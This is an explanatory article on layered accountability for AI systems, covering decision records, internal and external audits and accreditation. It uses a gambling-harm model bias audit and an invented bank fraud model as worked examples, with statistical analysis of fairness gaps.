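# Layered accountability for AI: documentation, internal audit, external audit and accreditation

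## What accountability means and what the four layers are

Layered accountability is a way of making organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) answer for what they do with it. It combines four procedures: the people doing the work record their decisions, internal auditors examine those records, external auditors examine them again, and an authority assesses whether the auditors are fit for the job. Finance has long used a similar approach. Interest in applying it to AI grew as companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of ethical principles. According to Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, researchers had found about a hundred sets by late 2020, most of them published since 2016, and publication alone had not convinced outsiders that anyone would follow them.

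Percy and colleagues include a version of "avoid unfair bias" in their guidelines for online gambling companies. If a bank adopted this principle and used a model to block card payments that look fraudulent, it would be hard to tell whether the bank was following the principle. A customer whose card is declined knows about one blocked payment, and a journalist could collect fifty such stories without learning how many payments went through. The bank holds every customer's date of birth, so the data scientist who built the model could work out whether it wrongly blocks older customers more often than younger ones, but perhaps nobody has asked. Even with those figures, the data scientist could not say whether a gap of two percentage points is "unfair", because the principle includes no threshold and no rule for choosing one.

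Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, found the same problem in the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI principles. Its signatories call for AI that respects people's autonomy, but the declaration doesn't define autonomy further or include any means of enforcement. The bank likewise needs a requirement specific enough that others can tell if it fails to meet it, and it needs to answer to someone entitled to ask about it.

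### Answering to somebody

Discussions of accountability usually start with a definition from public administration. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor, who has to give an account, and a forum, which receives it. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

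Bovens lists seven conditions for accountability. An actor must have a relationship with a forum (1) and be obliged (2) to explain and justify (3) its conduct (4). The forum must be able to ask questions (5) and pass judgement (6), and the actor may face consequences (7). In the bank's case, the actor might be the fraud team and the forum the board, or the actor might be the bank and the forum a financial regulator. The conduct is the running of one model over a stated period. People also use "accountable" in a different sense, to praise a bank's general good character. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later called this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguished it from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense that applies to the four layers.

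Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward actors. A consequence can be a fine, a prosecution, or just having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

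It also does not have to come from the forum. Public audit offices typically expose waste and recommend repairs, then leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, an auditor who finds that the bank's model wrongly blocks too many older customers can report this but likely cannot make the bank change the model. If no board, regulator or customer can act on the report, the bank is not accountable in Bovens's sense, however good the audit was.

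The obligation can be informal, and Bovens includes obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits. Including these seems generous, because a bank that can cancel a voluntary audit when the draft looks bad is only weakly obliged, and Bovens elsewhere rules out actors who are free to give whatever account they like.

Publishing information meets very few of these conditions. Suppose the bank puts the model's overall error rate on its website. The bank chose the figure, addressed it to nobody in particular, and need not answer questions about it. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability because a forum needs information, but openness does not oblige any particular forum to examine what is published. Williams and colleagues likewise describe transparency as information that an operator makes available before anyone looks for it, and say the core of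 accountability is being able to call the operator to answer. Readers may also not understand what is published. Lechterman (2021) recalls in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that when the discussion site Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

Publication sometimes changes behaviour. Bovens mentions that school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online, and that local head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, despite little evidence that many parents acted on the reports. But an inspector had examined each school first, and the school had not chosen what went into the report.

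*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) states that an organisation acting as its own forum is not accountable, because it answers only to itself. Internal audit only partly meets this objection. When a bank's fraud team answers to the board, the team is accountable to a second party, but the bank as a whole has still answered to nobody outside.

Identifying the actor can be as hard as identifying the forum. Bovens discusses the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out whom to question. The bank may have bought its model from a vendor, who trained it on another firm's data and built it partly from open-source software. Lechterman observes that better record-keeping would reduce the problem in cases where contributors failed to record what they did. In other cases, the chain of contributors is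 so long or complex that no record would let anyone separate their contributions.

### The vocabulary of auditing

Bovens's seven conditions include a judgement but no standard to judge by. Novelli and colleagues include a standard in their list of features, and auditing cannot start without one. Auditors call it a criterion, which is a stated requirement they compare the evidence against. The bank's criterion might be that, in each quarter, the share of genuine payments the model blocks must not differ by more than half a percentage point between customers over 65 and everyone else.

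*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows audit criteria to come from laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies, among other sources. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO issued with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that the requirements are set before the audit, so that auditors know what information to collect.

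A control is a procedure that the organisation carries out to meet a criterion and that leaves evidence. The bank's control might be a quarterly comparison of wrongly blocked payments by age, which a named manager reviews and signs. Evidence is any relevant information that an auditor can verify, such as the signed comparison or the payment log it is based on. Auditors generally work from samples, because they have limited time and money. They then compare the evidence with the criterion. ISO calls the result a finding whether it is good or bad, but many auditors use the word only for bad results. In this narrower and more useful sense, a finding is a statement that the evidence does not meet a criterion. After weighing all the findings, the auditor reaches a conclusion.

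The assurance level of that conclusion is how far anyone should trust it, which depends on what the auditor had access to and did. One auditor might read the bank's own summary and interview the manager. Another might draw a random sample from the payment log, recompute the rates and run test payments through the model. If both reported "no findings", the second report would deserve much more confidence.

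Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, somebody with an interest in using the product examines the supplier, as when the bank audits the vendor that sold it the model. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. ISO and IEC class an internal audit by a hired consultant as first-party, because the consultant acts for the company and under its control. A review that a company attributes to outside experts may therefore still be a first-party audit.

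ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as second-party, treating them as representatives of the users, while ISO's auditing guidelines classify statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The difference matters little because the company does not control the regulator in either case.

People also mix up evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation. A restaurant kitchen keeps them apart:

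- **Evaluation.** Somebody puts a thermometer in the fridge and reads 4°C. ISO/IEC would call this testing: measuring a characteristic by a set procedure. The reading alone is neither a pass nor a fail.
- **Audit.** An auditor arrives with a rule that the fridge must stay below 5°C, reads three months of temperature logs, asks who acts when the reading is too high, and reports whether the kitchen meets the rule.
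- **Certification.** An independent body issues a certificate stating that the kitchen meets a food-hygiene standard.
- **Accreditation.** An authority examines the body that issues the certificates, to establish whether it is competent, impartial and consistent. The authority's assessor may follow the hygiene auditor into the kitchen, but only to watch the auditor.

A company that runs its model through a bias benchmark has evaluated the model. To audit it, someone must also compare the result, and how the company got it, with a requirement.

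Not every certificate comes from an accredited body. ISO writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone, as its web page *Conformity assessment* explains, and its guidance on *How to become a certification body* leaves each certifier to decide whether to seek accreditation. The terms are also used inconsistently. Percy and colleagues use "accreditation" for Investors in People, a British award for how employers manage their staff, and for the Fairtrade labels on ethically sourced goods. In ISO/IEC's terms, these schemes are certification because they vouch for companies and products.

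### The four layers

| Layer | Who acts | What they look at | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision documentation | The people who build and run the system | Their own choices as they make them: options, reasons, evidence, dissent | The owner of the decision, and later the auditors |
| Internal audit | Employees or hired reviewers who did not do the work | Decision records, controls and test results, against the criteria | The organisation's board |
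| External audit | An independent outside party | The same material, and often the internal auditors' work, against stated criteria | The client, and others who rely on the conclusion, such as regulators or the public |
| Accreditation | An authority that assesses auditing and certifying bodies | Whether such a body is competent and impartial | The body itself, and everyone who relies on its audits or certificates |

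Certification has no row because it is one possible outcome of an external audit. Second-party audits, in which a customer audits a supplier, have no row because the customer usually keeps the result private, so nobody else can rely on it.

In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks organisations to keep the datasets, processes and decisions behind an AI system traceable. It gives documentation of key decisions and auditing as examples of how to show that the system works properly. Percy and colleagues proposed building the layers in the order of the table, starting with documentation that can support internal audit and "eventually" reaching accreditation. They argue that outside scrutiny works better once a company has examined itself.

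The layers meet Bovens's conditions of explanation, questions and judgement well, but they are weaker on consequences. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and an accreditation body can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. Other consequences depend on somebody acting on what the auditors report, such as a board that stops the model, a regulator with the power to fine, or a customer who leaves.

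### What accountability cannot settle

Every layer involves comparing conduct with a standard, but the comparison cannot show that the standard is right. Lechterman considers this the main limit on what accountability can do for AI. Accountability is a means of verifying compliance with principles people have already settled. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable, and so are software engineers who answer fully to superiors bent on profit at any social cost.

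The bank's difficulty is more ordinary. If fraudsters target customers over 65 more than other people, a model that blocks more of these customers' payments may protect them but also embarrass more of them at the till. Fairness could mean equal rates of false alarm, or it could mean equal protection from fraud, which may require unequal rates of false alarm. An auditor can establish whether the bank stayed within its half-point limit, but that does not settle which meaning the bank should have chosen. Lechterman adds that having many competing standards can reduce accountability, because companies can pick the least demanding one. A bank that writes its own criterion could pass every audit by setting the limit at ten points.

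Lechterman thinks accountability can begin before people agree on every standard. People already agree on some basic rights and obvious harms, and a forum can now hold companies accountable for violating those rights or causing those harms. Where people disagree, documentation and impact assessments at least give them something to examine, and may help them develop better standards. Percy and colleagues expect the same of their procedure for checking bias. Once a company has written down its measure of bias and the gap it will tolerate, a critic can ask for a stricter tolerance or a different measure, which is hard to do when the standard is only "avoid unfair bias".

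## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

Broad principles leave companies a lot of room for interpretation. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) argues that people tend to read principles either so strictly that automated systems become rigid or so loosely that they give no guidance. Loose readings also permit "ethics shopping", in which a company mixes principles from different sources to justify what it was already doing.

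A company can reduce this leeway by moving from the principle to a guideline for its industry, and then to a metric, a threshold, a control, an owner and evidence. Percy and colleagues followed much of this process for a model that predicts harm among online gamblers, and published enough numbers for outsiders to check their conclusions.

| Link | Gambling example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Justice |
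| Sector guideline | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair biases |
| Metric | How often the model detects players at risk, and how often it correctly leaves the others alone, by gender |
| Threshold | A tolerance of two percentage points |
| Control | Data scientists repeat the comparison every quarter |
| Owner | The head of responsible gambling signs the result and decides what to do if it breaches the threshold |
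| Evidence | The signed comparison, with the code and player-level results behind it |

Percy and colleagues specified the chain as far as the threshold. The control, owner and evidence in the table are illustrations, but an auditor would need something like them. Without an owner for the result, no one is required to respond when the model breaches the threshold.

### The gambling audit

Three of the paper's four authors worked for Playtech, which supplies software to gambling operators, so this was a first-party audit. Playtech's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It uses changes in how a player bets, deposits and withdraws money to predict whether the player will self-exclude, meaning ask the operator to bar them from gambling. Playtech uses self-exclusion as a stand-in for harm.

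Gambling experts at the company first turned five general principles into nine guidelines for their industry. They gave environmental impact less weight because their models are small compared with large language models, and they noted that requirements for fallback plans were meant mostly for robots and other physical machines. The team then turned the guideline on unfair bias into a six-step audit.

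The company first sets the scope by listing its complex algorithms, picking those where bias could cause material harm, and justifying why it leaves out the rest for now. The team picked the harm-prediction model, which was already a decision about whose harm matters most. A gambling company could instead have started with a model that decides who receives promotions, and examined which players those promotions encourage to keep betting.

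The second step is to list the categories of people who might be affected by bias, including any that the company cannot yet analyse. Playtech had no data on players' ethnicity, for example, but keeping ethnicity on the list lets somebody ask later whether to collect it. The team started with gender because researchers were concerned that problem gambling was increasing among women and that gambling data mainly showed patterns relevant to men. Caution about European data protection law had also led the industry to remove gender from its models.

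Step three is to choose a metric and a tolerance. The team chose the true positive rate, which is the share of self-excluding players whom the model flags, and the true negative rate, which is the share of other players whom it does not flag. For both, they set a tolerance of plus or minus two percentage points, based on how much the model's performance varied in ten-fold cross-validation. In this procedure, they split the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

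In step four, the analysis, the team first checked whether the model could be picking up gender indirectly through other variables. A random forest could not predict gender from those variables, so the team concluded there was little risk of this. They then compared the two rates at two operators, one focused on slots and the other on bingo. The last row below is an estimate from the other figures.

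| | Operator 1, women | Operator 1, men | Operator 2, women | Operator 2, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 67.0% | 65.3% | 53.7% | 46.5% |
| True negative rate | 94.4% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| Self-exclusion rate | 20.4% | 24.4% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Share of all players | 20.6% | 32.6% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Self-excluding players (estimate) | 182 | 345 | 1,141 | 355 |

The gap in true positive rates was 1.7 points at Operator 1, within the tolerance, and 7.2 points at Operator 2, well outside it. The team had chosen gender partly out of concern for women, but at Operator 2 the model missed men more often than women. Gender was not among the model's inputs, so removing a sensitive variable does not guarantee that a model works equally well for everyone.

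Step five is to make a plan and carry it out, taking account of costs and trade-offs. The team tried two redesigns for Operator 2. Putting gender back into the model narrowed the gap only by making the model worse at detecting women at risk, so the team rejected this redesign. They then trained three separate models, on women, men and players of unspecified gender, ran every player through all three and used the highest risk rating, so the operator did not need to know a player's gender. The gap fell by 44%, from 7.2 points to 4.0, with a small loss in overall accuracy.

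A redesign like this may need legal review. *Govern*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's online playbook for managing AI risks, points out that correcting bias with demographic information can conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. Playtech's method treats each new player the same way regardless of gender, which probably helps, but it still sorts the training data by gender.

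Step six is to monitor the model and record the audit's limitations. One serious limitation is that players could choose whether to give their gender, and about half did not (46.8% at Operator 1 and 53.1% at Operator 2). If men who gave their gender gamble differently from men who didn't, the measured gap could be wrong for men as a whole.

### How much the numbers show

Operator 1's pass is based on fewer than the 4,340 players evaluated, because only players who self-excluded count towards a true positive rate, and only those who gave their gender count towards the comparison. Percy and colleagues do not publish these smaller numbers, but a reader can estimate them by assuming that the published gender shares and self-exclusion rates apply to the players evaluated. The assumption about self-exclusion looks safe, because combining those rates with the true positive and true negative rates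 reproduces the published accuracy figures to within 0.1 points. The assumption about gender shares is less certain, because the paper labels them as training data.

On these assumptions, Operator 1 had 4,340 × 0.206 × 0.204 ≈ 182 self-excluding women and 4,340 × 0.326 × 0.244 ≈ 345 self-excluding men. The standard error of a gap between two rates, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one sample of players to another, is

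√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people behind them. For the two operators, this gives:

- **Operator 1:** √(0.670 × 0.330/182 + 0.653 × 0.347/345) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points
- **Operator 2:** √(0.537 × 0.463/1,141 + 0.465 × 0.535/355) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap. For Operator 1, it runs from about 7 points in men's favour to 10 points in women's favour. The true gap could be zero, or larger than the one that failed Operator 2, so the pass shows very little. To measure the gap to within two points, Operator 1 would have needed about 4,300 self-excluding players of each gender. At its self-exclusion rates, that would require roughly 21,000 women and 18,000 men, but it had only about 900 women and 1,400 men.

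Operator 2's interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. This is reasonable evidence that the model detected at-risk women more often than at-risk men, but the true gap could be trivial or very large. The redesigned model's gap of 4.0 points is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −2 to 10. Both versions were presumably tested on the same players, so the two gaps are not independent, and an auditor would need to see which players each version detected to find out whether the redesign helped.

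The tolerance was based on how much the model's performance varied across all players in cross-validation, but a gap between two much smaller groups varies more. Chance variation is also no basis for deciding how much unfairness is acceptable. With ten times as much data, the same method would probably have produced a much smaller tolerance, even though being missed would harm a player no more than before.

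"Plus or minus two" is also ambiguous. If it limits the gap between women and men to two points, the redesigned model still fails, with a gap of 4.0 points. If each group may be up to two points from a shared midpoint, the groups can be four points apart and the redesigned model just passes. An auditor could defend either reading, so the company needs to choose one before seeing the results.

The requirement should also specify in advance how to treat inconclusive data. A strict rule would pass a model only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, while a lenient rule would fail it only if the whole interval lies outside. Operator 1 would not pass under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, even Operator 2 would narrowly avoid failing, because its interval starts below two points. The lenient rule would also give companies a reason to collect less data, since small samples produce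 wide intervals. An audit of a system that can seriously harm people should use the strict rule, or at least report "inconclusive" as a separate result.

### Whom the model favours

Percy and colleagues describe the model at Operator 2 as biased in favour of women. This is true if the worst mistake is to miss somebody at risk. Applying the published rates to 1,000 women and 1,000 men gives a more complicated picture:

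| Per 1,000 players at Operator 2 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exclude | 171 | 187 |
| Flagged correctly | 92 | 87 |
| Missed | 79 | 100 |
| Flagged wrongly | 27 | 15 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 85% |

The model misses more men, but it wrongly flags women more often (3.3% against 1.9%). If a flag leads to a friendly message about taking a break, a false alarm does little harm and men are worse off. If it leads to a closed account, women might reasonably complain. The audit did cover false alarms, because they lower the true negative rate, but the gap of 1.4 points was within the tolerance. Measured as a ratio, the false alarm rate was over 70% higher for women. The choice to measure gaps in points or as ratios can therefore determine whether a model passes.

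A company cannot solve this problem by making every metric equal. Suppose a redesigned model detected 53.7% of the players who self-exclude in each of two groups and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the others. If 17.1% of the first group self-exclude, 77% of the flags in that group will be correct. If only 5% of the second group self-exclude, 46% of its flags will be correct, because it has proportionally fewer players to flag correctly and more to flag by mistake. When the detection and false-alarm rates are equal, the share of correct flags can match only if the groups self-exclude at the same rate or the model never raises a false alarm.

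Mökander and colleagues go further and describe several common definitions of fairness as mutually exclusive. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review of the field, also concludes that no single solution suits every case. The conflict between definitions also affects the people who use a model. The main theorem in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) is, roughly, that except in trivial cases, either the model or a rational person relying on it must discriminate. At Operator 2, for instance, a support worker with time for only a few calls might start with the flagged men, because their flags are more often correct.

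Somebody therefore has to choose, and a data scientist has no special authority to decide whether missing a gambler at risk matters more than a false alarm. Percy and colleagues suggest developing the bias categories and tolerances through consultation across the sector, including with diverse groups and people who have experienced gambling harm. This seems right for setting the tolerance and deciding which error matters more. Analysts can better work out how many players the test needs. The board should be responsible for deciding whether to keep running a model that fails the test, because it controls the money for fixing the model and can switch it off.

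### When the measure replaces the principle

A common objection to this approach is that people start to care about the number and forget what it was supposed to measure. The gambling case partly supports this. The principle was about unfairness to people harmed by gambling, but the metric covers people who self-exclude. Someone can lose their savings without asking an operator to bar them. If harmed men are less likely than harmed women to self-exclude, equal true positive rates could hide a serious failure to protect men.

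Playtech found a possible example of this problem when it plotted how the model's estimate of risk changed as a player did more of their gambling at night, with everything else held constant. The estimated risk fell for players who gambled almost entirely at night. Gambling experts doubted this, and one possible explanation was that self-exclusion was a poor measure of harm among the most intense gamblers. Until the team can fix the model, it advises operators to monitor these few players even when the model does not rate them as high risk.

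Companies can also satisfy a metric in ways that defeat its purpose. The first redesign narrowed the gender gap by detecting fewer of the women at risk, which would have counted as progress under a criterion that covered only the gap. The team rejected it because they also cared about the number of people they were protecting. A better criterion would require the gap to shrink without the true positive rate falling for either group. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, similarly warns that measures can be "oversimplified, gamed" or fail to account for differences between groups. It adds that a system may still be unfair after its harmful biases are reduced, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it.

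However, people can challenge a stated measure. The gambling experts could object to the risk curve because they could see it, and they could question self-exclusion because the team had named it as the outcome. But this works only if critics can see the measure and somebody is willing to change it. A metric kept in an internal file is easier to game than a public one, and it is no easier for outsiders to contest than a vague principle.

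Percy and colleagues warn that overcomplicated procedures can produce a "checkbox mentality" that discourages people from questioning things. Adding more metrics will not necessarily help. NIST's *Measure*, another part of the playbook, suggests regularly reviewing whether metrics are still useful and whether the people affected find them acceptable. It also recommends tracking complaints, appeals and reported errors, which can reveal harm that the chosen metric misses. For an operator, this could mean reading complaints from the families of gamblers who never self-excluded.

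### Where to find criteria

Companies can take some of their requirements from NIST's framework. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with a list of outcomes, and an auditor could use some of these outcomes almost unchanged as criteria. They include keeping an inventory of AI systems, documenting who is responsible for managing risks, and having executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. The framework is most useful for the parts of this process that involve owners and evidence.

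It is much less useful for setting the threshold. NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that organisations should set a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. It also calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and their exact thresholds. NIST's playbook suggests defining acceptable limits, planning what to do when a system exceeds them, and breaking down results by characteristics such as age and gender. It also suggests recording which metrics the organisation considered but did not use, and justifying any decision not to measure a risk. Following this advice, Playtech would have explained why it compared true positive rates and not the share of flags that were correct.

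ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, takes a more formal approach. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessment, data quality, event logs and suppliers. A company must compare its own controls with this list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it has included and left out, so an auditor can ask for the reason behind each omission. By contrast, users of NIST's framework can select the parts that suit them, and NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist.

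Despite this difference, neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST sets a limit on the gap between women and men, or between older and younger bank customers. A bank that set itself a very lax limit could probably satisfy both, provided it had assessed the risk and documented its decision.

Criteria written for one industry can be more specific. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) designed its CertifAIEd criteria for ethical accountability to be adapted into "profiles" for a sector or culture. The criteria assign duties to groups such as developers, operators and maintainers, and specify the evidence required, two steps that companies easily neglect. IEEE says the document is not an IEEE standard, so a company should not present it as one.

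Regulators can go further because they supervise many companies that make similar decisions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written an AI framework for its examiners that covers uses such as payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework, which calls AI "super intelligence", includes illustrative controls, a method for sorting systems into tiers by risk, and components on testing, documentation and internal audit. A bank that borrows these criteria at least knows what its examiners are likely to ask about.

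In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method may produce tests that suit the system better than generic ones do, but it leaves even more of the choices to the organisation being examined.

Borrowed criteria can also change for reasons unrelated to whether they work. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and NIST is now revising it. One outcome in the 2023 version is that diverse teams inform decisions on AI risk. A company that has adopted this as a criterion can keep it whatever NIST decides, but only if its own documents state the requirement in full. If they just refer to "the NIST framework", the company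 and its auditor may check against different versions.

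## Recording decisions while they are being made

Outsiders know how Playtech's team arrived at its two-point tolerance only because the team published its reasoning. Most choices about AI systems leave no such record. A year later, the people who made a choice may have left, and those who stayed know how it turned out, which biases their memory of why they made it. A decision record avoids this because it is written at the time of the decision. It sets down the choice, the options, the reasons, the evidence, any dissent and the owner.

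Organisations often lack such records without meaning to hide anything. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who design and run a system don't think to record how they did it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that developers working on several fast-moving projects at once tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional.

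### Which decisions need a record

Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of an automated decision system into twelve steps, each of which may need its own records. The steps run from procurement and problem definition, through data collection, training and testing, to deployment, the consequences of decisions, and any later audit or disclosure. Recording every choice in all twelve would make the important ones hard to find. A workable minimum for the bank's fraud model would cover decisions about its purpose, training data, metric, threshold, releases, exceptions to the bank's rules, and responses to incidents.

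Purpose, data and metrics rarely change, so one record of each may last for years. Exceptions are the easiest to leave unrecorded because they tend to be urgent and slightly embarrassing. If an engineer turns off a check on a Friday night because the model is blocking every payment at one supermarket, a three-line record is enough, but it should include who agreed and when the check will be turned back on.

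The record below is invented, but it has roughly the detail that a release decision needs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 3.2 of the card-fraud model to all customers on 19 October 2026, replacing version 3.1 |
| Owner | Head of payments fraud, who can also withdraw the model |
| Date | Signed 14 October 2026, 16:20 |
| Criterion | The share of genuine payments blocked may differ by at most 0.5 points between customers over 65 and everyone else |
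| Evidence | Test on 200,000 genuine payments from August. Version 3.2 blocked 1.1% of 40,000 payments by customers over 65 and 0.8% of 160,000 by everyone else, a gap of 0.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.4). In a separate test on confirmed frauds, it missed 24% by value, against 31% for version 3.1. Code, data snapshot and results are in the release folder |
| Options rejected | Keep version 3.1 for everyone: it misses more fraud. Keep version 3.1 for customers over 80 only: it blocked 1.5% of their genuine payments, against 1.7% for version 3.2, but with 5,000 payments this could be chance |
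| Dissent | The complaints manager wanted to delay the release. Customers over 80 face a gap of 0.9 points, which the criterion hides by grouping everyone over 65 |
| Reply to dissent | The owner accepts the figure but expects a delay to cost customers more in fraud. Staff will phone customers over 80 within an hour of a block |
| Review | 18 January 2027, or sooner if the monthly gap exceeds 0.5 points or the model blocks over 2% of genuine payments by customers over 80 |

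The dissent is probably the most useful entry. The release meets the criterion, so without the complaints manager's objection an auditor would see no problem. Because the objection is recorded, the auditor can ask whether staff made the phone calls, and the bank cannot later claim that it didn't know about customers over 80. But the bank also has a motive to leave dissent out, since the entry could help a customer who sues. A partial remedy is to let dissenters write their own entries, which the owner can answer but not edit.

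### Artefacts, events, reasons and arguments

A decision record is one of several kinds of documentation. Datasheets, model cards and system cards describe what a team has built. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset was collected, how it was processed, what it contains and who maintains it. A model card covers a trained model, including its intended use, its performance for different groups and its known limitations. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model.

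Software writes logs automatically, typically recording each event with a time, a model version, an input and an output. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains how to combine logs with other records. A log of individual predictions helps engineers find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, and experiment tracking lets them trace the model back to its training data.

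A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use by breaking that claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. The bank might claim that its model does not unduly burden older customers. This depends on the test payments resembling live ones and on staff correctly labelling which payments were genuine, and a critic can challenge either assumption. However, the party that wants to release the system usually writes the safety case, and it may choose evidence that favours release.

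Suppose the bank blocks an 84-year-old's payment at a pharmacy in November. An investigator can reconstruct from the log what the model received and did, but with the log alone might attribute the block to an unforeseen error. The model card gives the error rates the bank expected. The decision record shows that the head of payments fraud knew customers over 80 faced more blocks and released the model anyway. A safety case would set out why the bank considered the remaining harm tolerable.

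Cobbe and colleagues call systems whose records allow this kind of investigation "reviewable". They define reviewability as technical and organisational record-keeping that exposes the information needed to assess a system, its context and its outputs. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. A court can ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can ask the same about a model, without understanding its internal workings, by examining the inputs its designers selected, its training data and what staff did with its outputs.

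The information kept for reviewability should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to whoever will ask for an account. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can be as opaque as too little, whether the organisation overwhelms its reviewers deliberately or by accident. They also insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from written procedure. If the bank's manual requires a second person to approve each release, the bank still needs a record of whether someone did.

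Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability. A system is auditable if it can be independently assessed against set standards, even when nobody can explain its individual outputs.

### What a record can establish

A well-kept decision record can show who decided what, when, and on which evidence, but it can't show that the record itself is complete, sincere or true. The head of payments fraud might have released version 3.2 mainly to meet a quarterly target and left that reason out of the record. Two colleagues might have objected by phone without anyone writing it down. The August test might contain a bug that nobody noticed, so everyone involved could have honestly recorded a false result.

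Even the date needs protection. Software teams commonly use version control systems such as Git, which save each change with its author and time. But the time comes from the author's own computer, which anyone can set to last March, and a person with enough permissions can rewrite the history. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new record goes into the calculation together with the previous hash:

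hₙ = H(rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function, hₙ is the resulting hash, and ‖ means joining two values. If somebody edits record 40, hash 40 and every later hash will change. Git links its saved changes in much the same way. The bank could still edit record 40 and recalculate all the hashes from that point on, so it also needs to deposit the latest hash with an outsider, for instance once a day with a timestamping service. Anyone can then compare the bank's chain with the deposited hash.

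The outside timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. A dishonest bank could deposit two records, one predicting that the release would go well and one warning against it, and later produce whichever looked better. Numbering every record and giving auditors the whole chain makes this much harder.

Some tools produce such evidence automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes one, AIBoMGen, which creates a signed inventory of the datasets and software environment while a model is training. The signed inventory protects facts about the training run, but someone still has to write down why the team chose those datasets.

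If records have no outside timestamp, an auditor can look for signs that people wrote them after the decisions were made. Thirty records spanning six months may share one creation date, or a record may cite a test that finished a week after the record's stated date. Less conclusive signs include predictions that all came true, decisions with no close second option, a lack of any disagreement, and uniform wording throughout. Late records are not always dishonest. During an incident, staff should deal with the incident first and write it up the next morning, recording both the date of the incident and the date of writing.

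### What published documentation looks like

Decision records are mostly internal, so outsiders cannot count them or judge their quality. Researchers have instead studied what companies publish, which is nearly all about artefacts. Publications are only indirect evidence of how well a company records its decisions, because it may keep careful internal records and publish very little, or the reverse.

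*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources, computing power and usage policies. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization.

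Changes in method probably explain part of this fall. The 2025 edition added many new indicators, covered some companies for the first time, and relied on the researchers' own searches for six of the 13 companies. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to method, because companies could submit reports for the first time and released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Changes in method less easily explain cases where a company stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

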